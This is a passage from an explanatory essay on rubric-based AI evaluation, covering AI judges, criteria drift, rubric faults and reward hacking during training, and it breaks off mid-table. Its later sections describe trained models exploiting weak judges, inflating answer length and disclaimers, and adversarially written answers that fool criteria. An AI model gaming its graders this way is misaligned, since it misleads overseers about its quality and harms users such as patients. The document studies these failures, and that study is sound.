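Both the wording and the purpose affected every model's ratings, as they did people's. Memorization can't explain this, because the researchers wrote some of the stories after the models' training data ended. They had tried to match the new stories to the old ones. But people unexpectedly relied a little less on the wording in the new ones, and so did all four models in that experiment.

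In a second experiment with four newer, smaller models, the typical correlation between a model's ratings and people's average ratings was 0.91. This is weak evidence that the models considered the rule's purpose, because if people gave the wording twice as much weight as the purpose, a judge who ignored the purpose would still have a correlation of about 2/√5, or 0.89. The better evidence is that the purpose made a clear difference to every model's ratings, whichever instructions and rating scale the researchers used. The same was true of 2026 models such as GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5. The study therefore gives good reason to think that models can consider a rule's purpose. It doesn't test how they would act on their judgments, since someone could think that Louis had broken the rule and still let him in.

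### Models that follow the law

Experiments in which models act as judges give a different impression. In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) gave GPT-4o a simulated appeal in a war crimes case. They varied whether the lower court's decision agreed with precedent and how sympathetically the documents portrayed the defendant. Precedent strongly affected GPT-4o's decisions but sympathy did not, and no prompt they tried made it decide more like a human judge.

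Earlier researchers had run the same experiment on people. *Can Law Students Replace Judges in Experiments of Judicial Decision-Making?* (2024) reports that the decisions of 31 American federal judges varied with sympathy but not with the law, and that the reverse was true of 91 law students at elite universities. GPT-4o's decisions followed the students' pattern, varying with the law but not with sympathy.

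In a later experiment, GPT-5 had to decide which state's law applied to a car accident. It followed the law in every case, while federal judges did so 52% of the time. The judges were inconsistent and sometimes made factual or legal errors, according to *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, the University of Chicago Law School's account of an April 2026 lecture by Eric Posner.

One reading is that the judges showed wisdom the models lack. Cynthia Norton, an American bankruptcy judge, quotes Posner and Saran's view that the judges' apparent weakness is a strength, because judges are "able to depart from rules when following them would produce bad outcomes". Posner and Saran also argue that GPT-4o must be a worse judge than the professionals, because it decided like students and students are not better judges than professionals.

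That inference is weak. Judges are surely better than students at many things, but their being swayed by sympathy may still be a flaw. *Can Law Students Replace Judges in Experiments of Judicial Decision-Making?* calls it bias. Sympathy is also different from equity. Aristotle's judge asks what the lawmaker would have wanted in this case, and a lawmaker is very unlikely to have wanted more lenient treatment for war criminals who make a good impression. GPT-4o was therefore probably right to ignore sympathy in the war crimes experiment.

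The car accident is a better test. Researchers first gave that case to 61 federal judges, who had 50 minutes each. In *Law Matters -- Less Than We Thought*, Klerman and Spamann (2022) found no evidence that sympathy affected the judges' decisions, and at best weak evidence that the law did. In an earlier version, Klerman and Spamann (2021) were surprised that many judges chose full compensation even when the law seemed to require a cap on damages. If the law pointed to a cap in half of the cases, judges who always chose full compensation would follow it 50% of the time, close to the judges' actual rate of 52%. Perhaps these judges thought the cap was unfair to an injured person and found a way around it. This looks more like equity, although a legislature that caps damages has usually already considered injured people.

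### The case for predictability

The other reading is that GPT-5 did what a judge should do. People can plan around a rule only if they know how a judge will apply it, and someone who gets half as much compensation as another person with the same injuries has a fair complaint. *Evaluating Large Language Models as Judicial Decision-Makers* (2026) compared criminal sentences from several models with those from human judges. Every model came closer to the judges' average sentence than individual judges did. The paper treats this as evidence of accuracy, but the average could be too harsh or too lenient. The result is better evidence that the models would treat similar offenders alike.

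Departing from the rubric's text also causes mistakes. Suppose a rubric gives the wrong verdict on 20 of 1,000 replies. A judge who may overrule it corrects 16 of those but also wrongly overrules 3% of the 980 correct verdicts, or about 29, leaving 33 wrong verdicts instead of 20. Letting the judge overrule the rubric reduces errors here only if the judge wrongly overrules fewer than about 1.6% of the correct verdicts. It might still be worthwhile if the 16 corrected verdicts were about missed deadlines and the 29 new errors were about the length of a letter.

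Designers of AI judges can choose how much freedom to give them, but may find it hard to get a judge that falls between applying the rules rigidly and disregarding them. *Law, Justice, and Artificial Intelligence* (Katz and Zamir, 2026) compared three models with laypeople and legal professionals in about 50,000 decisions. The models largely ignored justice when told to follow the law and disregarded the law when told to decide by justice, while people balanced the two. Asking the models to predict what a judge would decide made them somewhat less rigid, but they remained far more rigid than people.

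This fits with Nunes and colleagues' results if models understand purposes but take an instruction to follow the rules very literally. An AI judge with a rubric usually has that kind of instruction, so it may behave much like the text-only judge in the argument. The three models in Katz and Zamir's study are from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may be better at balancing, but somebody would still have to decide what balance to ask for. *AI and Constitutional Interpretation* (Coan and Surden, 2024) similarly argues that language models can't eliminate the need for human judgment in constitutional law.

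Some AI judges don't even follow the criteria as written. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reversed the meaning of HealthBench criteria and left the replies unchanged, so the verdicts should have reversed too. The AI judge changed its verdict on only 16.8% of the replies from a Gemma model and 32.2% of those from a Llama model. Mistral-7B, a small model, wrote the reversed criteria, so some may have been faulty, but that could hardly explain so many failures. Perhaps the judge was mostly deciding whether the reply was good in general.

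### Finding criteria by grading

The argument so far assumes that whoever writes the criteria knows what they want but can't foresee every case. Hart's point about the toy car suggests, more troublingly, that people may not know what they want until they see the case. Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024) observed this in *Who Validates the Validators?*

They had built a tool called EvalGen, which suggests criteria for a task and writes several possible automatic checks for each one, either as code or as instructions to an AI judge. Meanwhile, the user marks a sample of outputs good or bad, and EvalGen selects the checks that best match those marks. Nine professionals who had built products with language models each tried it for up to 40 minutes, thinking aloud. All of them started with the same task, in which GPT-3.5 had to pick out up to three well-known people or things from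 each of 100 tweets and describe them, without treating hashtags as names. One participant changed the task to judging the tweets' sentiment.

Seven participants began with criteria, mostly ones that EvalGen suggested, and two began by grading. Both who graded first found it very useful, and one said some of the rules they discovered weren't in the instructions to the model. A participant who had started with criteria regretted it and thought the tool should make everyone look at 20 examples first.

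Participants' criteria changed as they graded, which Shankar and colleagues call *criteria drift*. Some participants wanted to add a criterion when they saw a new kind of bad output, and others reinterpreted a criterion they already had. Two began by failing any output that included something other than a proper noun, but after seeing more outputs, they wanted to require only that most of the items were proper nouns. One participant said, "I think it's hard to know until you see it." Two others understood the ban on hashtags in different ways. If a tweet contained "#Nike", one didn't want Nike on the list at all, while the other wanted Nike without the hash sign. EvalGen gave both of them the same check, which looked for the hash sign, so it suited only one of them.

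People had to grade outputs to find their criteria, seemingly for several reasons. They couldn't list mistakes they had never imagined a model making. A word like "hashtag" seemed clear until they had to choose between two meanings to grade an output. And they couldn't sensibly decide how strict to be before they knew what the model could do, just as a buyer may not know how much they care about a garden until they see house prices.

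The last reason should worry anyone who relies on the resulting criteria. The participants who relaxed the rule about proper nouns may have realised that the original rule was needlessly strict, or they may have got used to a mediocre model. The change in the criterion looks the same whether grading has corrected the standard or lowered it. Consistency also caused a problem when one participant twice marked an output as bad, despite not thinking it was bad, to match earlier grades.

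The study had only nine participants, all developers with little time. On average, they rated how well the final checks matched their grades at 3.8 out of 7. Shankar and colleagues doubt that the criteria would have settled after another hour or two, because the changes depended on the outputs and new outputs keep coming. Drift would probably slow down as the same kinds of output recurred, then start again with a new model. Teachers also revise their marking schemes as they discover which mistakes students make, so drift isn't unique to AI.

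Researchers are now trying to automate some of this. *RubricCraft* (Hasanbeig, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a request to add a column of totals to a spreadsheet. One attempt uses formulas, and another pastes in the same numbers, which won't update when the data change. A rubric that checks only the numbers scores both equally, and this gap is easy to miss until someone compares the two attempts. Rubrics that a model wrote from the task and the original spreadsheet alone passed 42.6% of wrong spreadsheets, while rubrics from the paper's own method passed 29.5%.

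Most of that improvement probably didn't come from looking at attempts, because the method also used detailed instructions and the differences between the original spreadsheet and a correct solution, and most of its first drafts needed no repair. In a smaller but more relevant comparison, attempts by three different models led to repairs on 20 tasks where a single attempt had revealed no problem. AI reviewers examined 19 of these repairs and judged that 11 improved the rubric, 4 made no difference and 4 made it worse. Some of the harmful repairs lowered the standard by accepting a mistake that all three models had made.

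Other methods look for gaps more directly. *Rubricon* (2026) has a model write responses meant to satisfy the current rubric, then turns any remaining defects into new criteria. *Feedback-to-Rubrics* (2026) revises criteria by comparing AI and expert comments on the same piece of work. *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2025) adds criteria during a model's training.

### When rules and verdicts correct each other

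Philosophers have given a favourable account of revising criteria to fit verdicts, though the practice may seem to make the criteria pointless. In *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955), Nelson Goodman argued that we give up a rule of logic if it leads to a conclusion we can't accept, and reject a conclusion if it breaks a rule we aren't willing to give up. Rules and conclusions are justified, on his account, when they agree after these adjustments. John Rawls applied the idea to ethics in *A Theory of Justice* (1971) and called the result *reflective equilibrium*.

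The participants who used EvalGen did something similar. They changed a criterion when it led to a verdict they couldn't accept, and several also went back and changed grades. On this account, changing criteria during grading is not suspicious as long as graders sometimes keep a criterion and change the grade instead. Otherwise, the criteria only describe the graders' own reactions. But a grader who only ever changes the grades makes the same mistake as the judge who turns away the ambulance.

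The main objection to reflective equilibrium is that it may only make prejudices more consistent. Suppose a manager grades job interviews and prefers applicants who speak confidently. On reflection, the manager adds "speaks with confidence" to the criteria and lowers two grades that don't fit. The criteria and the verdicts now agree, but they are still biased if confident speakers are no better at the job. Stephen Stich and Richard Nisbett made this objection to Goodman in 1980. Many people believe that a run of red at roulette makes black more likely, and some would still believe it after careful thought, but their consistency doesn't make the inference good.

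Rawls's partial answer was to count only *considered judgments*, the ones people make when they are calm, well informed and have nothing to gain. Norman Daniels later developed the idea of a *wide* equilibrium, in which rules and verdicts must also fit with everything else we have reason to believe, including facts about the world. The manager would then have to consider how past hires had performed. This helps a great deal when such facts exist, but less with a question like how much quiet to trade for a child's pleasure, where people could reach different equilibria without anyone being wrong about the facts.

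It then matters whose verdicts are included. The developers in the EvalGen study graded lists of names that others would presumably have to use, and those people had no say in the criteria. One suggestion from the study was to keep collecting grades from other people, possibly including the product's users.

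## The ways a set of criteria can be wrong

Grading real work reveals gaps in the criteria one case at a time, but a reviewer who knows which faults rubrics usually have can find some of those gaps sooner. *RIFT* (Qi, Dickens and colleagues, 2026) lists such faults, based on 85 rubrics, some written by people and some by AI models. Three experts criticised the rubrics over four rounds, revising the list after each round, until new rubrics revealed no new kinds of fault. *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment* (Aich and colleagues, 2026) uses a later version of the list with nine faults.

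Three of the nine faults make a rubric hard to apply consistently. A criterion may depend on a vague word such as "clear", require the judge to verify a fact without supplying the answer or a source, or combine several requirements into one verdict. The other six can mislead even a judge who makes no mistakes.

### Faults that accurate judging won't fix

The table groups these faults slightly differently, mostly with examples adapted from Aich and colleagues.

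| Fault | Task | What the rubric does |
|---|---|---|
| Something important is missing | Write a 200-word email with a subject line | Scores tone and grammar, but not the length or the subject line |
| Something irrelevant counts | Write a haiku about winter | Gives all its points for academic citations |
| A proxy replaces what matters | Make a recommendation | Rewards ten advantages and ten disadvantages, relevant or not |
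| A criterion is too rigid | Write code that reads a data file | Demands one software library when several would work |
| The weights are wrong | Write a memo on whether to freeze a project | Gives 5 points for the filename and 1 for the right recommendation |
| Trivial points make up for a vital failure | Advise a patient on a medicine | Gives most of its points to a clear, friendly answer with a lethal dose |

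A missing criterion is the hardest problem to notice because there is nothing on the list to object to. Qi and colleagues count a requirement as missing only if the request implies it. The housing deadline counts as missing because the woman pasted in a decision that stated it. The furniture shop's Christmas sales wouldn't count because the request for a contract didn't mention them, even though they determined how high the liability cap needed to be.

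Irrelevant criteria and proxies can look alike, but a proxy usually correlates with what matters until somebody optimizes for it. Before the four-hour rule, hospitals that gave antibiotics promptly were probably treating pneumonia better than slower ones. An irrelevant criterion, such as whether a haiku includes academic citations, doesn't correlate with quality even before anyone optimizes for it.

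A criterion that is too rigid rejects good work, which is the opposite of the mistake a missing criterion causes. The demand for Reading pipe was too rigid if Kent only wanted pipe of that quality. Duplicate criteria unintentionally give one quality extra weight. A rubric with 5 points each for "clear writing", "clarity of prose" and "writing is easy to understand" gives 15 points for clarity.

The last fault in the table can occur even when the weights are sensible. According to *ExecRubrics* (2026), rubric-based systems still mostly add up weighted checklist items. Suppose a vital criterion has a weight of 10 and twenty minor ones have a weight of 1 each. Work that fails the vital criterion and meets all the others scores 20/30, or 0.67. Work that meets the vital criterion and half of the others gets the same score, so training on the score would not favor the second piece of work over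 the first. Harvey's all-pass rule for legal work prevents minor criteria from making up for a vital one, but it penalizes a trivial failure as heavily as a vital one. A compromise is to cap the score whenever work fails a vital criterion.

These faults are common, even in rubrics that people wrote. Experts in Qi and colleagues' study found a missing requirement in 47% of the human-written rubrics and 37% of the AI-written ones. They thought 63% of the human-written rubrics were too rigid or graded the wrong thing, compared with 20% of the AI-written ones. The AI-written rubrics were more often vague. The size of the gap in rigid or misdirected criteria is uncertain because the experts agreed less often about this fault than about any other. The samples were also small, since the percentages imply only about 19 human-written and 30 AI-written rubrics.

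### Asking a panel what is essential

Charles Lawshe, an American psychologist who worked on employment tests, proposed a way in 1975 to check a test's contents before anyone sits it. People who know the job say whether the skill behind each question is essential to the job, useful but not essential, or unnecessary. The *content validity ratio* (CVR) compares the number who answer "essential" with half of the panel:

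$$\text{CVR} = \frac{n_e - N/2}{N/2}$$

Here $n_e$ is the number of panel members who call the item essential, and $N$ is the size of the panel. The ratio is 1 if everyone calls the item essential, 0 if exactly half do, and −1 if nobody does. In a panel of five, $N/2$ is 2.5, so four votes give (4 − 2.5)/2.5 = 0.6 and three votes give 0.2.

Aich and colleagues apply the ratio to rubric criteria. Suppose the author adds a fifth criterion, about the deadline, to the original four for the appeal letter and gives it a weight of only 1. Five housing advisers then rate all five criteria.

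| Criterion | Weight | "Essential" votes | CVR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explains why the decision was wrong | 4 | 4 | 0.6 |
| Identifies the decision by date and number | 3 | 4 | 0.6 |
| Asks for a specific remedy | 2 | 2 | −0.2 |
| Fits on one page | 1 | 0 | −1.0 |
| Tells her to appeal by Friday | 1 | 5 | 1.0 |

Five votes are few enough for a criterion to win a majority by chance. If each adviser tossed a coin, at least three would call a given criterion essential 50% of the time, at least four 19%, and all five 3%. Lawshe therefore required a unanimous vote from a panel this small. By his standard, the advisers have established only that the deadline is essential. Aich and colleagues set a lower bar for separating core criteria from secondary ones, and count any criterion with a ratio above zero as core.

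The ratio ignores the weights, so Aich and colleagues also calculate *failure score retention*. This is the share of the full score that work keeps if it fails an essential criterion and meets all the others:

$$\text{retention} = 1 - \frac{w_k}{\sum_i w_i}$$

Here $w_k$ is the weight of the essential criterion. The deadline has 1 of the 11 points, so its retention is 10/11, or 0.91. The reply that tells the woman to wait for her doctor's note therefore scores 0.91. The useful reply warns her about Friday, but its letter runs over a page, so it also scores 0.91. The author has repaired the omission, but the two replies still tie. A weight of 5 for the deadline would break the tie, but lowering the retention to 0.5 would take a weight of 10.

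The rubric for the project memo is worse. It gives 15 of its 16 points for the filename, one reported figure and clear headings, so a memo that recommends the wrong decision can still get 94% of the points. Aich and colleagues contrast it with a version that gives 5 of 9 points for the recommendation, which limits such a memo to 44%.

### Damaging rubrics on purpose

To test whether measures like these can identify a fault, Aich and colleagues made 720 damaged versions of 60 expert-written rubrics. The rubrics came from GDPval, a test of professional work such as reports, and Terminal-Bench, which tests AI agents on computing tasks. For one fault, the researchers deleted criteria. For most of the others, an AI model rewrote some of the criteria, for instance to reward a keyword or a heading instead. The researchers knew how each rubric had been damaged, so they could check a diagnosis without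 relying on anyone's opinion.

A classifier that used the measures named the fault correctly 75.0% of the time, compared with 56.7% for an AI model asked directly.

This comparison favours the classifier, which had the changes in the measures between the original rubric and the damaged one, while the model had only one rubric. Somebody with a new rubric also has no clean original to compare it with. The result is therefore better evidence that the measures could catch a bad edit to a trusted rubric than that they could diagnose problems in a new one.

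Comparing a rubric with its original matters most when criteria are missing. Deleting half of the criteria removed 7.3 per rubric on average, but the panel rated the remaining ones about as highly as before. The clearest sign of damage was that the list was shorter, which nobody could see without the original. Merging criteria was misleading in another way, because it made them seem more relevant on average. Aich and colleagues warn that an author could raise any such average by merging criteria, without improving the rubric.

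The content validity ratio detected damage best when the damage changed what a criterion asked for. Turning half the criteria into easily gamed proxies lowered the average ratio by 2.8 standard deviations. Making them too rigid lowered it by 2.0, and making them grade the wrong thing lowered it by 1.9. The ratio also fell further as the damage spread to more criteria, so it roughly indicated how bad the problem was. But damage like this is fairly blatant. A model told to write a misdirected criterion will probably write one that another model recognises, whereas an expert's honest mistake may be much harder to spot.

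### An expert panel without experts

Aich and colleagues also examined the weights in the original rubrics. Of the 48 rubrics they could score, 10 gave more weight to less essential criteria. They report a mean failure score retention of 0.950, so failing an essential criterion would lower the score by only 5% on average.

That is less alarming than it sounds, because much of it comes from the length of the lists. If deleting half of the criteria removed 7.3 on average, the rubrics averaged about 15 criteria. With equal weights, work that failed one of 15 criteria would still keep 14/15 of the score, or 0.93. Better weights would help, but when the score adds up a long list of criteria, a single failure will usually lower the total only slightly unless that criterion has an enormous weight or can cap the total.

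GPT-5.5 simulated the "expert panel" behind all of these ratings by playing five experts, each with a one-line profile based on the task. For a review of how ambulance crews had handled heart attacks, the experts were a medical director, a senior paramedic, a cardiologist, a compliance officer and a documentation auditor, with no one representing the patients.

Lawshe's ratio is informative because people with separate experience of a job are unlikely to all make the same mistake. When one model plays all five roles, the votes all come from the same training, so a unanimous vote may be closer to one opinion than to five. The coin-tossing figures assume independent votes, so they don't apply to that panel.

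This problem mostly doesn't affect the diagnosis result, because the right answers came from the known damage, not the panel. The finding about weights depends entirely on the panel. Experts wrote the ten rubrics, and GPT-5.5's judgments about what mattered most differed from theirs. That is a good reason for a person to recheck the weights, but it doesn't show that the experts were wrong.

Aich and colleagues repeated part of the damage test with a panel of three other models, two from Anthropic and one from Google. The average ratio fell by similar amounts, so the effect isn't specific to GPT-5.5. This doesn't show whether human experts would have given similar ratings.

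### Writing answers to fool the criteria

AI models can be poor at seeing how someone might game a rubric. When Qi and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro a set of 50 rubrics, neither model identified any of the four that human experts had marked as easy to game. In *PReMISE*, Roy, Pujari and colleagues (2026) take the more direct approach of trying to game each criterion.

One AI model writes 500 answers per criterion, each meant to score highly while violating the criterion's intent. A second model scores the answers from 0 to 10. A third, without access to the scores, classifies each answer that got at least 7 as genuine or an exploit. The *Verified Fool Rate* is the share of all attempts that score at least 7 and are classified as exploits. For example, one criterion required a response to base all its claims on evidence. An attacker can imitate evidence with citations and technical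 terms that don't support the claims.

Roy and colleagues study general criteria that apply to many requests. They derived their own from people's choices between pairs of answers, and 46.4% of the attacks on these criteria succeeded. They then had an AI model revise the wording, using a fixed set of repairs. Some repairs added an instruction not to reward superficial features such as headings. Others capped the score, for instance at 2 out of 5 for factual accuracy if the answer contained any false claim, or stopped minor merits from making up for a core failure. After the revision, 36.0% of attacks succeeded. A more aggressive set lowered this to 29.9%, but AI judges then agreed with one another less.

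The criteria that judges agreed on most were not reliably the hardest to fool. The table compares Roy and colleagues' criteria with those from three other methods. Agreement is given as Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means the agreement expected by chance.

| Source of the criteria | Agreement between AI judges | Verified Fool Rate |
|---|---|---|
| AgentEval | 0.58 | 33% |
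| Inverse CAI | 0.56 | 52% |
| PReMISE, before repair | 0.53 | 46% |
| PReMISE, after repair | 0.52 | 36% |
| Auto-Rubric | 0.32 | 30% |

A low fool rate isn't always a good sign. Auto-Rubric's criteria were so narrow that, on one dataset, the average criterion applied to only 3% of requests, so the attacker had little to exploit. AgentEval's criteria are broad qualities such as helpfulness, so it is hard to say exactly when an answer violates one. Comparing the same criterion before and after a repair is probably more informative than comparing different kinds of criteria.

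The rates are approximate. Three people checked 42 high-scoring answers and decided by majority vote that 6 of the 22 the third model had called exploits were genuine answers. The model had also missed 3 of the 19 that they considered exploits. A more skilful attacker might find exploits that this one didn't.

The repairs barely changed how well a judge using the criteria could predict which of two answers people preferred (65.0% before and 64.9% after), probably because ordinary answers seldom exploit the wording. Someone who tested a rubric only on ordinary answers could easily miss its loopholes.

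### Spoiling a good answer

A simpler test is to make an answer worse and see whether its score falls. Sharma, Kenstler and Liu did this in *RubricRobustness* with HealthBench and WildBench, which covers more general questions. They reversed the meaning of sentences, deleted parts of answers, or added irrelevant text.

Reversing sentences lowered the scores sharply, with slopes of about −0.38 on HealthBench and −0.55 on WildBench. If the slopes describe the change from no reversed sentences to all of them, reversing a tenth of an answer would lower its score by about 4 points out of 100 on HealthBench and 5 or 6 on WildBench. Irrelevant text had much less effect. Sharma and colleagues often had to alter more than 35% of the sentences before the score fell by a quarter.

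The plain-language summary of *RubricRobustness* calls it a blind spot when a rubric gives a padded answer most of the points. I agree if the reader is a worried patient who has to find a single instruction among paragraphs of filler, but a rubric meant to measure only medical knowledge could reasonably score the answer that way.

A test that reverses many sentences at once is also easy for criteria to pass. Suppose an answer has 30 sentences and the criteria check 10 of them. Reversing 10 sentences at random will change at least one checked sentence more than 99% of the time, but a single random error has only a one-in-three chance of being in a checked sentence.

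In *When Rubrics Fail*, Farrow, Li and colleagues (2026) had an AI model add one mistake to a medical answer, such as a wrong dose or a missed warning, without reference to the criteria. The score often stayed the same on HealthBench, HealthBench Professional and another medical test, LiveMedBench. In one example, a dose a hundred times too high made practically no difference to the score. Twelve reviewers, mostly doctors and medical students, checked 117 of the altered answers, with two reviewers for each. In 80% of their reviews, they judged that the error would change the patient's diagnosis or treatment.

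Farrow and colleagues also compared 490 pairs of correct and false answers, and found that criteria about specific medical facts helped most in telling them apart. For the most detailed rubrics and the hardest pairs, their figures imply that the correct answer scored higher 77% of the time. Without the criteria about facts, this fell to 47%, mainly because many more pairs tied.

This seems to conflict with *PReMISE*, where specific criteria were easier to fool than broad ones, but the two kinds of specific criteria are different. "Base all claims on evidence" describes a way of writing, which an attacker can imitate. "Gives a maximum of 4 grams of paracetamol a day for a healthy adult" contains the fact itself, so an answer with a different dose fails.

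A criterion like that only protects against errors about paracetamol. When Farrow and colleagues added criteria for known types of error, the rubrics caught more of them, but somebody had to identify the types first. Checking an answer's claims against outside sources also caught errors the rubrics had missed. Both methods flagged some of the original answers too, and some of those flags may have been correct, since an AI model had written the answers.

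## What happens when a system is trained on incomplete criteria

If a rubric doesn't check for wrong doses, an answer with a wrong dose gets a higher score than it deserves. Training a model on that rubric is worse, because training makes high-scoring answers more common, including those that scored well by mistake.

### From a score to a reward

In *reinforcement learning*, a model produces answers, receives a reward for each, and changes so that well-rewarded answers become more likely. With a rubric, the model typically writes 8 or 16 answers to the same prompt, and a program compares each answer's rubric score with the group's average:

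$$A_j = \frac{R_j - \bar{R}}{s}$$

Here $R_j$ is the score of answer $j$, $\bar{R}$ is the average score and $s$ is the standard deviation. $A_j$ is the answer's *advantage*. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely, then repeats this for thousands of prompts.

Suppose a model writes four replies to the woman who has lost her housing benefit, and the judge applies the original four criteria.

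| Reply | Advice about Friday | Score | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meets all four criteria | wait for the note | 1.0 | +1.34 |
| Letter runs over a page | appeal by Friday | 0.9 | +0.45 |
| Asks for no specific remedy | wait for the note | 0.8 | −0.45 |
| Leaves out the date and number | appeal by Friday | 0.7 | −1.34 |

The two replies that advise waiting average an advantage of +0.45, and the two that warn her average −0.45. This step therefore makes the harmful advice slightly more likely, even though no criterion concerns the deadline. This happened by chance in these four replies, and such effects should roughly cancel out over many prompts.

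The errors from omitting a quality don't cancel out if that quality competes with something that earns points. Most rubrics mainly reward content, so a model trained on them can score higher by adding content even if its answers become less focused, because focus earns no points. The lawyer with the checklist bonus neglected the client's business for the same reason.

### Goodhart's law

In a 1975 article on monetary policy, the British economist Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical pattern tends to break down once a government uses it for control. *Goodhart's law* now usually means that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. The four-hour rule for pneumonia is an example. In AI, *reward hacking* means raising the score a system is trained on without improving what the score is meant to measure, or while making it worse.

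Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) studied this in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, before training on rubrics became common. They trained against a proxy, a model that had learned to predict people's preferences without written criteria, and used a second, fixed model to stand in for the people. According to *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026), the "true" reward, given by the second model, at first rose roughly with the square root of how far training had moved the system being trained from its starting point, and then declined.

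Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, found the same rise and fall with written rubrics, even though these state what the developer wants. They trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, on medical rubrics with GPT-4o-mini as the judge, and had a stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, grade its answers to other medical questions. The stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while GPT-4o-mini's score for the same answers kept rising, to 72%.

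### A fault in the judge or in the rubric

A gap like that could come from the judge or from the rubric. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) designed an experiment to separate the two causes in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They trained Qwen2.5-7B, another small model, on about 12,500 medical prompts or 19,800 science prompts, each with its own rubric. For each subject, they trained one version with a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, and another with a much stronger judge, GPT-OSS-120B. A panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 then applied the same rubrics to the same answers, so any difference between the panel's scores and the training judge's had to come from the judging.

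The weak judge made many mistakes, and the model learned to exploit them during training. Every 25 steps, the researchers looked at the criteria the judge had newly marked as met. In medicine, the panel unanimously rejected 39% of these at the start and 65% by the end. With the strong judge, the figure stayed between 15% and 21%. Both judges made similar mistakes, such as giving full credit when an answer did only one of two required things, or inferring a statement that the answer never made.

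*MetaRubric* (Fan and Yoon, 2026) describes a case in which a model was required to ask where a patient lived. The model only remarked that guidelines differ between regions, but the judge passed it. Fan and Yoon also took 1,000 answers and deleted the content that a criterion required. GPT-4o-mini still gave credit in 82% of the cases where it had given credit before the deletion. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) built known biases into a judge so that they could identify when a model began to exploit them.

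A better judge removes most of this problem, but Mahmoud and colleagues found that the rubric could still mislead training. They compared the medical model trained with the strong judge to the untrained model. Judges using the rubric preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts. When the same three AI models judged without the rubric, they preferred the untrained model on 78.4%. They also rated the answers from 1 to 7:

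| Quality | Untrained | Trained | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 | −0.85 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 | −2.91 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 | −1.10 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 | −0.15 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 | −1.02 |

The answers had almost tripled in length, from about 2,100 characters to 5,800. Mahmoud and colleagues think this happened because of what the rubrics rewarded. They used an AI model to sort 12,956 criteria. Of the total weight, 90.2% was for including something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a heading, and only 8.6% was for avoiding something, such as a false statement. During training, the answers went from including 27.6% of the rewarded items to 42.5%, with the largest gain in safety disclaimers. Their success at avoiding things fell slightly, from 51.6% to 49.6%.

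This imbalance is understandable because someone writing criteria can list the facts an answer needs but not every way it might be wrong or tedious. The researchers acknowledge that the evidence that the imbalance caused the decline is only correlational, and they trained each version only once.

The judges who worked without the rubric still had instructions to rate conciseness and relevance, and to score a long list with several errors below a shorter, accurate answer. These criteria favour the untrained model, so the 78.4% partly reflects them. Even the correctness scale counts errors, so an answer three times as long with the same proportion of false claims would get a lower mark. That still seems fair for medical advice, since a patient could act on any of the errors.

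The decline was smaller on HealthBench's questions, where the overall rating fell by 0.24. This probably has more to do with the questions themselves. Mahmoud and colleagues say it fits HealthBench's more balanced criteria, which give 22.5% of their weight to things to avoid. But the balance of those criteria can't explain the smaller decline, because the trained model was the same and the judges who gave the overall rating didn't use HealthBench's criteria.

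### Why adding up points favours cheap ones

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) found a similar reversal and offers another explanation. The study trained Qwen3-4B on medical rubrics, and an AI judge, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, graded its answers against two sets of HealthBench criteria. *Coverage* was the score on the detailed criteria specific to each conversation. *Appropriateness* was the score on the physicians' consensus criteria, such as whether the answer makes an emergency referral clear.

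Averaged over three training runs, coverage rose from 26.6 to 32.1 and appropriateness fell from 54.1 to 26.0. Most of the fall came early. When the researchers repeated the training and checked the model every 50 steps, appropriateness had dropped from 55.8 to 35.9 by step 50. In one test, a user wrote only "My baby has a fever." The trained model replied with 10,890 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria, one of which requires that the emergency referral not be so wordy that it distracts the user from seeking care.

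The study blames the way the rubric adds up points. If $p_i$ is the chance that an answer meets criterion $i$, the expected score is

$$\mathbb{E}[R] = \frac{\sum_i w_i p_i}{\sum_i w_i}$$

Raising $p_i$ by a small amount therefore adds that amount times $w_i/\sum_i w_i$ to the score, however easy or hard the criterion is. Deciding whether a patient needs an ambulance takes medical reasoning that a small model often gets wrong, while a reminder to drink water takes one sentence. If both have the same weight, the model can raise its score much faster by adding the reminder.

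The alternative is to group related criteria and give points only if the answer meets every criterion in a group. Suppose four criteria are worth one point each. An answer has a 10% chance of making the right decision about urgency and a 50% chance of meeting each of three easy criteria, and these chances are independent.

| Improvement | Gain if points add up | Gain if all four must hold |
|---|---|---|
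| One easy criterion, from 50% to 90% | 0.40 | 0.04 |
| The decision, from 10% to 20% | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| The decision, from 10% to 20%, once all the easy criteria are at 90% | 0.10 | 0.29 |

When the score is a sum of points, a large improvement on an easy criterion is worth four times as much as a small improvement on the decision. With grouping, improving the decision is worth slightly more at first, and far more once the easy criteria are nearly always met.

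The incentive was visible before any training. The researchers edited the untrained model's answers to 300 medical prompts and measured the change in reward on a 100-point scale. Naming a relevant item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points. Deleting the most important advice lowered it by only 0.9, and recommending a needless, risky test didn't lower it at all. When they grouped the criteria without changing their wording, naming an item no longer raised the reward. Deleting the key advice still lowered it by only 0.8, so grouping didn't remove every bad incentive.

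### Missing criteria or additive scoring?

The two explanations correspond to two faults that reviewers look for in a rubric: it omits something important, or it lets trivial points make up for a vital failure. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* tested several changes that help compare the two explanations.

| Reward used in training | Appropriateness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 54.1 | 26.6 |
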